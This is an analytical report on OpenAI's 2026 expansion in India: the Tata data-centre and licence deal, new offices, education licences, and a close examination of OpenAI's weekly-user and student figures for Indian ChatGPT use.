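# OpenAI's expansion in India since the AI Impact Summit of February 2026

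## What OpenAI announced in New Delhi in February 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, presented a programme called OpenAI for India in February 2026, during the week of an international AI summit in New Delhi. The programme covers a data centre with the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, as well as business licences, training and two new offices. By OpenAI's count, more than 100 million people in India were then using ChatGPT every week.

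### The products and how OpenAI counts their users

OpenAI measures ChatGPT's audience in weekly active users, meaning people who used the service at least once in a given seven days. Light and heavy users count equally, as do free and paying ones. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly active users worldwide in October 2025 and was reportedly nearing 900 million by the time of the summit, according to TechCrunch's *India has 100M weekly active ChatGPT users, Sam Altman says*.

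Individuals can use ChatGPT for free or pay a monthly subscription for higher limits. ChatGPT Go is the low-priced subscription, which OpenAI sold first in India, and ChatGPT Plus is the next tier up. Companies buy ChatGPT Enterprise licences for their employees, and universities buy ChatGPT Edu licences for staff and students.

Two other products, Codex and the API (application programming interface), matter for the business side. Codex is an AI agent for writing software. A user can give it a whole task and it works through the steps, and people now use it for other office work too. The API lets companies use OpenAI's models inside their own products. Their software sends requests to a model and they pay by use, so a customer of a travel site might get an answer from an OpenAI model without opening ChatGPT. In November 2026 OpenAI began processing some API requests on machines in India,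 according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026).

### OpenAI in India before the summit

OpenAI had been in India for less than two years. In April 2024 it hired Pragya Misra, its first employee in the country according to Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026). For more than a year after that, OpenAI had no office in India and no India-specific price, while more and more Indians used ChatGPT.

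Both gaps began to close in August 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go at under $5 a month and committed to an office in New Delhi. Accounts differ on when that office opened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later dated the opening to August, as did TechCrunch, but W.Media's *OpenAI, Tata Group to develop AI-ready DC capacity in India* describes the August news as a plan to open an office later in the year. The safest reading is that OpenAI announced the office in August and had it running by the time of the summit. OpenAI also started the OpenAI Learning Accelerator, a programme for Indian teachers and learners.

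The company then made ChatGPT Go free for a year for Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, as 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Altman published the 100 million figure a little over three months after the offer began.

### A summit for the Global South

The India AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The government had planned five days but added a sixth because of the crowds at the exhibition. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, South Korea in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The Bletchley summit focused on safety, especially the dangers of the most advanced models. The emphasis had moved considerably towards investment and use by the Paris summit, and it moved further in that direction in New Delhi.

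India's government billed the event as the first global AI summit in the Global South. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) set out three principles (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. One group dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered skills, inclusion, science, efficiency, access to computing and data, and economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observed that the organisers prioritised questions that the earlier, safety-focused summits had not, including how AI gets to the people who are hardest to reach, who controls the resources needed to develop it, and whether rules shaped mostly by the leading AI companies can serve developing countries.

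Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the summit on 19 February, with President Emmanuel Macron of France and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, among the guests. Organisers expected more than 20 heads of state and government and around 60 ministers, according to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). More than 200,000 people had registered online by the opening day, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026). The heads of the big AI companies also attended, including Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands when the company leaders lined up with Modi, according to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026).

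India had two somewhat conflicting reasons to speak for the Global South. The first was a grievance that many countries share. Jett and Perlo summarized the pitch as a demand that Washington and Beijing should not write AI's future alone, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described hopes that "middle powers" could stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping the benefits. The second reason was commercial. Modi told his guests that any AI model that succeeds in India can work anywhere, and he invited them to design and develop in India and deliver to the world, which meant courting the same American companies whose dominance was part of the grievance.

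The summit's commercial results were more concrete than its diplomatic ones. Its formal result, the New Delhi Declaration, is a nonbinding statement on sharing AI's benefits widely and places no obligation on OpenAI or any other company. Fortune reported that 88 countries and international organisations backed it, including the United States and China, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative* put the number above 90. Nolan (2026), in *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*, reported that the investment firm Blackstone was leading a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company. The chipmaker AMD was expanding a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Tata Group's IT services company, which would soon become OpenAI's main partner in India.

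### Altman's article of 15 February

The day before the summit, the Times of India published an article by Altman, *India has a head start on AI*. Deccan Herald's *India has all ingredients to be a full-stack AI leader* quoted it at length. ("Full-stack" here means taking part at every level of the industry, from data centres to finished applications.) Altman wrote that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users in India, second only to the United States, and that India had more students using ChatGPT than any other country. In November 2026 OpenAI's managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, said that the country now ranked first in weekly users but gave no new total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

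Altman spent most of the article arguing what should follow from those numbers. He distinguished between access to AI, adoption (using it in classrooms, offices and public services) and agency (the ability and confidence to benefit from it). He wrote that when people have the tools but use only a fraction of their capabilities, the resulting "capability overhang" would leave the economic gains with a few. To address this, he proposed wider AI literacy, more computing and energy infrastructure, and the use of AI in everyday work.

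Three days later, OpenAI announced something for each of these: courses and student licences for literacy, a data centre for infrastructure, and ChatGPT at Tata for everyday work. Alongside the announcement, the article looks a lot like the case for a product launch. Its argument may still be right, but readers have reason to be careful with its numbers, since Altman chose them to show that India was ready for what his company was about to sell.

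### The company's announcement of 18 February

OpenAI (2026) published *Introducing OpenAI for India* on the third day of the summit. This is the text to hold the company to, because it contains the actual commitments. They come under four headings:

- "Laying the foundation for India's sovereign AI infrastructure": OpenAI will become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of TCS, beginning with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt.
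- "Driving enterprise transformation across the Tata ecosystem and beyond": Tata plans to roll out ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS, which also intends to use Codex across its software teams.
- "Upskilling Indians and advancing education through certifications and curriculum development": OpenAI will expand its certificates in practical AI skills in India, with TCS as the first participating organisation outside the United States, and is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences through partnerships with educational institutions.
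- "Expanding our local presence in India": OpenAI plans to open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru later in 2026.

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. OpenAI "will" become HyperVault's customer, but the gigawatt is only "potential". Tata "plans" to deploy ChatGPT Enterprise and "intends" to use Codex, so it can go slowly or stop. Only the offices have a deadline within the year. The data centre has no opening date, and "the next several years" is too long a schedule to be missed by December 2026.

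OpenAI also did not say how much money any of this involved. Its rivals had given figures. PIB listed commitments of 1.5 trillion rupees (very roughly $17 billion) from Microsoft for data centres and AI training, 2.9 trillion from Amazon by 2030, and 1.25 trillion from Google for a one-gigawatt AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. In OpenAI's arrangement, by contrast, payments go both ways. OpenAI rents space in a data centre that Tata builds, and Tata buys software licences from OpenAI. The published terms do not show which company pays the other more, or how much of its own money OpenAI is putting into India.

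Some of the announcement was older news. OpenAI listed eight Indian companies as recent partners, including the payments company PhonePe and the travel site MakeMyTrip, and said it had already announced the education partnerships. The Tata agreement was the main new element, and Tata appears in three of the announcement's four sections.

"Sovereign" AI usually means AI that a country can run on its own soil and under its own control. OpenAI promised the first of these, saying its most advanced models would run in India, with shorter delays and with data residency, which guarantees that a customer's stored data stays in the country. Answering requests on servers in India, known as local processing, is a separate commitment. The models would still belong to an American company. OpenAI described the project as part of Stargate, its programme of very large data centres, which suggests that India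 is joining OpenAI's network more than building its own.

### Altman's speech of 19 February

Altman spoke at the summit the next day, in a fifteen-minute slot. He did not mention Tata, the data centre or the new offices, all covered in the company's announcement, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He made two claims that the announcement did not contain: that more than a third of India's weekly users are students, and that India is the fastest-growing market for Codex. Both therefore rest on Altman's word, and he did not define "student" or give a baseline for the growth. He was less definite about India's growth as a whole when he talked to reporters the same day. "Maybe it's the fastest at this point," he said, before adding that it was certainly the fastest for Codex, as IANS's *India’s AI opportunity is amazing* (2026) reported.

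Most of the speech was about AI in general. Altman said that early versions of "true superintelligence", systems that could do the jobs of top scientists and company heads better than they can, might be only a couple of years away. He said that data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do by the end of 2028, but acknowledged that OpenAI could be wrong. Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data* led with that forecast and gave India's user numbers after it.

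Altman then argued for spreading AI widely, because centralising it in one company or country "could lead to ruin". Modi had used similar language when he inaugurated the summit, but he meant something rather different. His idea of democratising AI included open code and shared development, so that young programmers everywhere could improve the systems. Altman talked about wide access, individual agency and a public say in how the technology develops. OpenAI for India gives people more ways to use OpenAI's models, but nothing in the announcement opens up their code.

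Altman also said that AI would disrupt current jobs and that "it'll be very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI models. A day earlier, he had announced a partnership with TCS, which earns much of its revenue by selling the labour of Indian software engineers to foreign companies. He argued that people have always found new and better things to do when technology took their old jobs, but he did not discuss what that might involve for India's IT workers.

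Altman had written in the article that OpenAI would "soon" announce new ways of partnering with the Indian government, but it had not done so by the end of the week. The programme of 18 February contains no agreement with the government itself, though it mentions government workloads that the data centre could one day handle, and its education partners include two public institutions, the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. Altman met Modi during the summit, and PMIndia's *CEO of OpenAI meets Prime Minister* (2026) reproduces a post of 20 February in which the prime minister called it "a very good meeting indeed". In the rest of the post, Modi invited the world to invest in India's young people.

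## How many people in India use ChatGPT

OpenAI last published a user count for India in February 2026, when it reported 100 million weekly users. Its executives have since said that the number has doubled and that India has overtaken the United States. Their statements imply that around 200 million people in India were using ChatGPT each week by November 2026, or roughly one in six of its users worldwide. OpenAI has not published that figure, and outside estimates are too rough to confirm it.

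### The February count

Altman wrote in his Times of India article that ChatGPT had 100 million users in India, and three days later OpenAI announced that it had "more than 100 million". The announcement did not separate free users from paying ones. Free users probably make up most of the total. *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI's economists published the same month, reports that most ChatGPT users worldwide pay nothing.

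India's 100 million users in February 2026 were about one in nine of the nearly 900 million weekly ChatGPT users reported worldwide by that month. Measured against the 800 million that ChatGPT had in October 2025, the share is one in eight, but that compares counts from different months. OpenAI's own publications don't settle the worldwide total for February, since its economists still wrote "over 800 million" that month.

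India has more than 1.4 billion people, so 100 million weekly users is about 7% of the population. Altman ranked the United States first, so it must have had at least 100 million weekly users among its roughly 340 million people, or at least 29%. An American was therefore at least four times as likely as an Indian to use ChatGPT in a given week. OpenAI reported in a paper on the capability overhang that the United States and India lead in total users, while small rich countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands lead in the share of people who use ChatGPT.

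### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said exactly what counts as "use" in its headline figures. The nearest thing to a definition is in OpenAI Signals, its public data series on how people use ChatGPT, which counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). Signals covers only individual plans and excludes users under 18. OpenAI has not said whether the 100 million figure also excludes under-18s, which could make a real difference because so many of ChatGPT's users in India are students.

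The count could also overstate or understate the number of people using ChatGPT. Someone with a personal account and a university account might appear twice, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it removes duplicates. A family sharing one account would appear once. Nothing public shows which effect is larger.

For the maps in Signals, OpenAI infers a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* warns that this may be inaccurate for mobile networks, proxies and VPNs (services that route a person's traffic through another place). If the national count uses the same method, someone in India whose VPN runs through Singapore would count as a user in Singapore. Errors on mobile networks probably affect the national total less than figures within India, because a phone that appears to be in the wrong city is usually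 still in the right country. One such figure, which Business Today (2026) reported from OpenAI's data, is that ten cities hold nearly half of the country's users.

OpenAI reports weekly users, which is a stricter standard than monthly users because everyone active in a given week also counts as active that month. But Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* argues that weekly counts are easier to inflate, since a company can time a new release to raise usage in the week it reports. OpenAI dated the Indian count only to a month, so outsiders can't tell whether it describes a typical week. School terms and exams could also affect the number, if Altman is right that students are more than a third of India's users.

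OpenAI has published a lot about what Indians do with ChatGPT, but almost all of it is in percentages. *How India uses ChatGPT* breaks messages down by topic, age and purpose but doesn't give the number of messages the average Indian user sends. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated in late October) ranks countries by messages per inhabitant, not per user, and contains no user counts by country.

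Nobody can calculate the number of users from those rankings. The first release of the data gave each country's rank but not its share of messages, and OpenAI calculated the ranks from a worldwide sample of 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy. OpenAI (2026) also cautioned that changes in rank reflect relative movement, not total usage. The biggest climbers in the first quarter of 2026 included the Dominican Republic and Haiti, which each rose nine places.

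Messages per user would be useful to know because new users tend to use ChatGPT less. OpenAI found in its June analysis that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. India's audience has just doubled, so it will have many new users, and the country could rank first in weekly users but much lower in messages per user.

### India passes the United States

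In mid-October 2026 Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, visited Bengaluru for a developer event. He said that twice as many people in India were using ChatGPT as a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). He also said that "our products" reached more than 1.2 billion people worldwide every week, which could include products other than ChatGPT.

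The Economic Times published an interview with Singh, the head of OpenAI in India, on 3 November. He said that India had become ChatGPT's top market by weekly active users and that its weekly user base had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *ET Says India Has Most ChatGPT Weekly Active Users* (2026). He attributed the growth to people finding "relevance and deep use cases". India overtook the United States, according to 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026). Singh gave neither the current total nor the January figure, so EconoTimes concluded that nobody could work out the number of users from the doubling. 杨 reported that Singh separately told the Times of India that India was ChatGPT's largest "consumer" market, so it is unclear whether the ranking includes business and university licences.

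Other OpenAI leaders soon repeated the ranking. On 8 November, the headline of *Sam Altman y ChatGPT* (2026), in Guatemala's Prensa Libre, linked Altman's name to India's lead. On 16 November, *India Beats US in ChatGPT Users* (2026), in the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam, credited Altman with revealing it. The next day Misra, OpenAI's first employee in India, wrote on LinkedIn that India was "ChatGPT's largest country", according to Rediff. These statements offer limited corroboration because Altman, Singh and Misra all work for OpenAI and presumably rely on the same internal count.

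The change probably came between late June and early November. Altman ranked India second in February, and *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) still described it as OpenAI's second-largest market on 27 June. The change could have come earlier if the June description only repeated Altman's February ranking.

### What the doubling implies

If India had about 100 million weekly users in January, a doubling would bring the number to about 200 million. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). About one in six users would then be in India.

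The January base is the weakest part of the calculation, since OpenAI's count dates from February. Moderate errors in it don't change the picture much:

| Weekly users in January | Implied weekly users in November | Share of ChatGPT's users worldwide | Share of India's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 180 million | 15% | 12% |
| 100 million | 200 million | 17% | 14% |
| 110 million | 220 million | 18% | 15% |

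If growth was steady, the number of users would fall between the first two rows. Doubling in ten months requires growth of about 7% a month, so 100 million users in February would mean roughly 93 million in January and 187 million in November. However, OpenAI said "more than" 100 million, and Singh's "doubled" is presumably rounded too.

The doublings that Raji and Singh described aren't quite consistent. Raji compared October 2026 with October 2025, while Singh compared early November with January. If both were exactly right, and little changed between the two interviews, India had no more users in January 2026 than in October 2025. That would be odd, because ChatGPT was growing worldwide during those months and OpenAI had just started giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go.

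The most likely explanation is that Raji was speaking loosely. An audience that doubles in ten months grows about 2.3 times in twelve at the same pace, and an executive talking to a newspaper could easily call that "twice as many". The two men may also have used different measures, since Singh referred to weekly active users and Raji to people using ChatGPT. Both statements can be roughly true, but together they don't establish the January number.

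It's also possible that the number of ChatGPT users in India didn't grow that winter. In December 2025 Deccan Herald wrote that at least one in eight ChatGPT users was in India, which on a world total of 800 million means at least 100 million people. If so, India had reached 100 million a couple of months before Altman announced it, and both doublings could be exact. But because the newspaper's figure came before Altman's, it was probably an outside estimate, so it isn't strong evidence.

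ChatGPT's worldwide user total rose by a little over 300 million, from nearly 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in November. If India added about 100 million of those users, it accounted for nearly a third of the increase, with less than a fifth of the world's population. This fits Raji's comment to Business Standard that much of OpenAI's growth was coming from India.

Much of that worldwide growth was recent. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that ChatGPT was just short of a billion weekly users at the end of July, although OpenAI had aimed to get there by the end of 2025. By 6 August, OpenAI was writing of "more than 1 billion people" in *From asking to doing* (2026). Fry said in November that ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in two months. The previous 200 million had taken most of a year.

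A jump that fast calls for some caution about the Indian numbers too, because a weekly total includes people who try a new feature once and don't come back. Singh's interview also appeared one day before the first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out. Those users can drop back to the free plan, so they may still be counted, but OpenAI's November statements came too early to show how many stayed.

Even 200 million users would be only about one in seven Indians, and many of them would probably be English speakers. OpenAI found in June that the most used languages on ChatGPT after English were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. India ranked first or second in users by then, so Hindi's absence from that list suggests that most Indian users write to ChatGPT mainly in English.

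### Outside estimates and rival chatbots

Some outside figures suggest that India was ahead of the United States much earlier than OpenAI has said. In December 2025, Deccan Herald called India ChatGPT's largest user base and reported more than 110 million downloads there since launch, compared with nearly 80 million in the United States. But downloads are a poor guide to weekly use. They include people who deleted the app after a day, may count someone with two phones twice, and leave out people who only use the website. Leaving out website users probably lowers the American number more than the Indian one, since Americans are more likely to have a computer.

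Estimates from the tracking company Sensor Tower also suggest that India already had more ChatGPT users than any other country when Altman ranked it second. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users were outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. That leaves a little over 90 million for the two countries together, fewer than Altman claimed for India alone.

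Altman's February ranking could still be correct if the share outside North America was 87%, because the two countries would then have had 117 million users between them. It probably is correct, since Altman had access to OpenAI's own records, while Sensor Tower has to estimate from outside, and he had no obvious reason to understate India's rank in an Indian newspaper just before an Indian summit. The Sensor Tower estimate does support the broader claim that India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, alongside the United States, Brazil, Japan and France. A representative survey of Indian households would be a better test than app data or downloads, because it would count people instead of accounts or installations.

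Even with more users in India than in any other country, ChatGPT could trail a competitor there. Its main rivals have an advantage in reaching Indians because Google can offer Gemini on Android phones and Meta can offer Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Raji himself described India as an Android-first market.

OpenAI's economists wrote in February that the company had the largest consumer user base of any AI tool, but this was a global claim. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares how quickly ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude grew after launch, but doesn't rank them by users in India. A fair comparison in India would need counts that cover the same period and define users the same way. A monthly figure for Gemini, for example, would look larger than a weekly figure for ChatGPT even if the two had identical audiences. Many people also use more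 than one chatbot and would be counted by each company, so user counts can't be read as market shares.

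## Students and young adults as the main users

OpenAI estimates that users aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of ChatGPT messages in India. The company also says that more students use ChatGPT in India than in any other country. This is probably true, but OpenAI has never published the number behind it. Its education programme covers only a tiny part of those students, and there is very little evidence so far on whether Indian students learn more or less when they use ChatGPT.

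### The claim about students

OpenAI (2025) was already saying in August 2025, when it launched the Learning Accelerator, that India had the largest student population on ChatGPT, with "millions" of students using it for homework and exams. Altman repeated the ranking in his February article. Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for India and Asia Pacific, repeated it in September 2026 and still gave no figure more precise than "millions", according to *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

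The nearest thing to a count of student users comes from Altman's speech at the summit, where he said more than a third of India's weekly users were students. With 100 million weekly users, that is at least 33 million students. The United States has roughly 19 million college students and 17 million high-school students, or about 36 million in total. If 60% of them used ChatGPT every week, India would still have more student users even if students made up only 22% of its weekly users. China has enough students to compete, but OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. India would therefore still rank first even if Altman's figure was quite a bit too high.

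Altman's figure of one-third, or 33 million, is hard to believe if "student" means someone enrolled at a college or university. India's government counted about 43 million such students in 2021–22, and 33 million would be more than three-quarters of them. The figure more likely includes many of India's nearly 250 million schoolchildren, and perhaps people preparing for competitive exams or teaching themselves to program. OpenAI could have identified students from declared ages, a survey or what people write about, and each method would give a different total.

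If students still made up a third of the roughly 200 million weekly users implied for November 2026, they would number about 67 million, far more than India has in higher education. Either schoolchildren are a very large part of ChatGPT's users or the student share has fallen as ChatGPT has spread.

### What the age data cover

*How India uses ChatGPT* reports users' ages but not whether they are students. Users aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of all messages in India, compared with about a third worldwide. They have sent more than any other age group since mid-2024, when they overtook users aged 25 to 34. Together the two groups account for 80% of messages in India. Some news reports applied that figure to people under 30, which makes the audience look younger than it is.

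Indians aged 18 to 24 send more than twice as many ChatGPT messages as their share of the adult population would suggest. They make up about an eighth of India's population and less than a fifth of its adults. OpenAI called their share of messages broadly consistent with India's population, 40% of which is under 25, but most of that 40% are children, whom the data exclude. India's young population explains only some of their high share of messages.

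The data have several other limits:

- They leave out whatever students send through a university's ChatGPT Edu licence.
- Users declare their own ages, and the age breakdown leaves out anyone who hasn't declared one. A 16-year-old who claims to be 18 counts as a young adult.
- The Indian figures stop in November 2025, the month in which the free year of ChatGPT Go began, so they miss nearly everyone who joined because of it.
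- They are shares of messages, not of people.

The last of these matters most for the student claim. If users aged 18 to 24 send 48% of messages, but each sends one and a half times as many as an older user, they make up only 38% of users. OpenAI hasn't published messages per user by age, so outsiders can't make this correction.

The audience may also have aged since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent most messages worldwide, but those over 35 were gaining share. India's audience roughly doubled during 2026, and much of the growth may have come from older people, since so many young people were already users.

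### Homework, code and advice

About 35% of messages on individual plans in India concern work, compared with about 30% worldwide. Work was the main use in India until early 2025. The change would fit a user base that began with software engineers and office workers and later gained many students, though OpenAI doesn't test this explanation.

A little over 35% of non-work messages are requests for practical guidance, which includes learning and how-to advice. About 20% are requests for information, and nearly as many involve writing. The remaining quarter covers self-expression, technical help, images and anything OpenAI couldn't classify. At work, Indians mostly want help with writing and technical problems. In around 45% of work conversations, they ask ChatGPT to carry out a task, such as drafting a document, rather than answer a question.

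Indian users also ask nearly three times as much about coding as the global median (presumably the middle country in OpenAI's ranking) and nearly twice as much about education and learning. Telangana and Karnataka, the states that contain Hyderabad and Bengaluru, lead the country in coding.

Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) overstated one of these comparisons. OpenAI found that ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers in India use the data analysis tool about four times as much as the global median. The article applied that multiple to ChatGPT as a whole in its headline and to "technical tasks" in its text. Most Indian users pay nothing, and those who choose Plus or Pro over a cheaper plan are likely to be unusually heavy users. Rediff also reported that 75% of messages were unrelated to work, while OpenAI's figure was nearly two-thirds. The 75% figure can't be right,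 because the same article says 35% of messages were for work.

OpenAI's *Top chats from college students in India* is a collection of prompts that students have used. The first is from a student who wants full marks in an exam, describes its format and asks to be taught everything important for it. OpenAI picked the examples from more than 50 that students had shared, so they don't show what students typically ask.

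A survey by the Central Square Foundation, an Indian education charity, covers the under-18s missing from OpenAI's data. It included 12,500 households and 2,500 teachers in ten states and ran from July 2025 to January 2026. EducationWorld reported that 35% of the school students who used education technology used generative AI for learning. They used it mostly for practice and clearing up confusion (73%), followed by new skills or translation (48%) and test preparation (32%). The survey asked about AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many of these children use ChatGPT. Of the children who knew about generative AI, 72% thought it worked like a search engine, which would make them likely to trust an invented answer.

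More men than women seem to use ChatGPT in India. OpenAI doesn't record gender, so it guesses from first names. A little under 60% of Indian users have typically masculine names and a little over 40% have typically feminine names. Worldwide, feminine names have had a slight majority since the summer of 2025. The Indian gap narrowed over the year before the report. OpenAI describes the split as a share of users in one place and a share of messages in another, and the two can differ. It also leaves out names it can't classify, so the estimate probably covers Punjab poorly, because many Sikh first names are common to both sexes.

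### Ten cities and everyone else

In April 2026 OpenAI published its first "Capability Gap" report on India, about where in the country people use AI and how well they use it. The top ten cities had nearly half of India's users but less than 10% of its population. If those shares are rounded to half and a tenth, 100 million weekly users would mean that about 34% of the roughly 145 million people in the ten cities use ChatGPT each week, compared with about 4% of the 1.3 billion people elsewhere. Residents of those cities would be roughly nine times as likely to use it. Delhi and its surroundings had the highest rate of use, and Business Today reported that adoption was about three times as concentrated as in the United States, Britain, Brazil or Germany.

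The real gap may be smaller if OpenAI relied on IP addresses here too, since these can make villagers using mobile networks appear to be in a city. The growth in users gives some reason to suspect this. If the ten cities still accounted for half of 200 million weekly users, about 70% of their residents of all ages would be using ChatGPT every week. Either most of the growth since February has come from outside those cities, or the location data overcounted their users.

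The gap between leading and lagging cities is larger still for advanced use. Daily Excelsior's *India among world’s most advanced AI users but adoption uneven* cites a gap of four times in coding, nine times in Codex and other developer tools, and up to 30 times in data analysis. The ratios become very large when hardly anyone in the lagging city uses the tool. Because they compare the top with the bottom, they also don't show how far a typical smaller city is behind Delhi.

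OpenAI also ranked India among the top five countries for use of "thinking capabilities" per person. According to Punjab Kesari's *India ranks among world's most advanced AI markets* (2026), the ranking counts the reasoning tokens used by ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. The ranking therefore describes paying subscribers, not Indians or ChatGPT users in general. In its paper on the capability overhang, OpenAI treats these tokens as a measure of how advanced someone's use is, and finds that a typical power user consumes seven times as many as a typical user. But a student who pastes in a difficult physics assignment and copies out the answer would also score highly, because the tokens measure how much reasoning the model does.

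Learning made up a large part of AI use in Assam, Odisha, Manipur, Tripura and Chhattisgarh, all far from the main technology hubs. Students may well be the first to take up ChatGPT in these states. The high share could also mean only that few people there use it for office work. OpenAI did not publish the number of learners in each state.

### Licences, courses and grants

OpenAI began its education programme in August 2025 with a bigger promise than it made at the summit. It planned to distribute about half a million ChatGPT licences, with training, within six months. The licences were for teachers in government schools, through the Ministry of Education; technical colleges, through their regulator, the All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE); and teachers at a group of private schools. OpenAI called India a "lighthouse" for its education strategy and said it would not push paid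 sales, according to OHeraldo's *OpenAI Offers 500,000 Free ChatGPT Licences in India*. It also gave the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras $500,000 for long-term studies of AI and learning, with a commitment to share the findings openly.

Shukla (2025), in *AICTE partners with OpenAI to provide 1.5 lakh free ChatGPT Go licenses*, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed with AICTE to provide 150,000 free ChatGPT Go licences, each lasting six months. The free year of ChatGPT Go began two months later, so students soon had little reason to want the AICTE licences. The six months ran out in February 2026, and OpenAI has not reported how many teachers and students received a licence.

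The 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences of February 2026 are a different product. A university gets accounts with stronger security, along with training, guidance for each discipline and rules for responsible use. OpenAI announced six institutions, and CIO&Leader's *OpenAI Teams Up with India’s Leading Universities to Build AI-Ready Talent* shows that their commitments varied a lot. The Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad and the University of Petroleum and Energy Studies (UPES) were deploying ChatGPT Edu across their campuses. IIT Delhi would only "explore receiving" it, and OpenAI left the institute off the list in its OpenAI for India announcement. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences would explore uses in medical teaching and might set up a centre for them. Manipal Academy of Higher Education and Pearl Academy, a design school, planned to bring AI into their courses.

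IIM Ahmedabad and Manipal also agreed to offer OpenAI's certificates in practical AI skills. Students elsewhere could take courses on AI basics and ChatGPT from the Indian online education companies PhysicsWallah, upGrad and HCL GUVI. These courses could reach far more people than the university licences, but OpenAI set no target for them.

By September the list of universities had grown to include IIM Indore and DIT University, but Gupta still gave the total as more than 100,000 people. In February OpenAI had said it would support that many students, faculty and staff "over the coming year", so the number began as a target. No public information shows how many people have activated an account or how often they use it. Gupta gave one figure for completed training, the more than 350 educators at Delhi Public School Bangalore North who had finished OpenAI's course for teachers. On its Academy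 site, OpenAI cites the school's own finding that many of them now use ChatGPT for teaching and planning, though this doesn't show what their pupils learn.

India has about 43 million students in higher education, so 100,000 licences come to one for every 430 students, and some of them go to staff. Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, reported a larger deal in November with a single American university system, covering more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff for $1.2 million a year, or about $2 a person. OpenAI's announcements don't include what the Indian universities pay.

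The licences are also unlikely to narrow the gap much between the ten cities and the rest of the country, although OpenAI presented them as one of its remedies. IIM Ahmedabad and the medical institute in New Delhi are among the most selective institutions in the country, while Manipal, UPES and Pearl Academy are private. Many of their students would probably use AI anyway, and so would many of the academics to whom OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Plus in November (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India*, 2026). The 2025 plan for teachers in government schools was much better aimed at the gap, but it is the part of OpenAI's plans with the least evidence of delivery.

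### Whether students learn more

If India had at least 33 million student users in February, ChatGPT Edu covers about 0.3% of them. Nearly all the others use ordinary ChatGPT on their own accounts, without a teacher. The most useful evidence would therefore come from Indian students using a chatbot as they please, but no one has yet published results from an Indian trial of this.

The closest is an experiment in government schools in Rajasthan, which Bhardwaj and Bhutoria (2026) registered as *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning*. They randomly assigned 22 schools to revise with a custom version of ChatGPT and 21 to revise without it. From late December 2025 to late February 2026, teachers prepared Classes 7 and 9 for their annual mathematics and science exams by using the system on a classroom smartboard in two or three half-hour sessions a week. It generated explanations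 and practice questions at three levels of difficulty. The other schools did the same amount of revision, so any difference should come from the AI rather than extra teaching.

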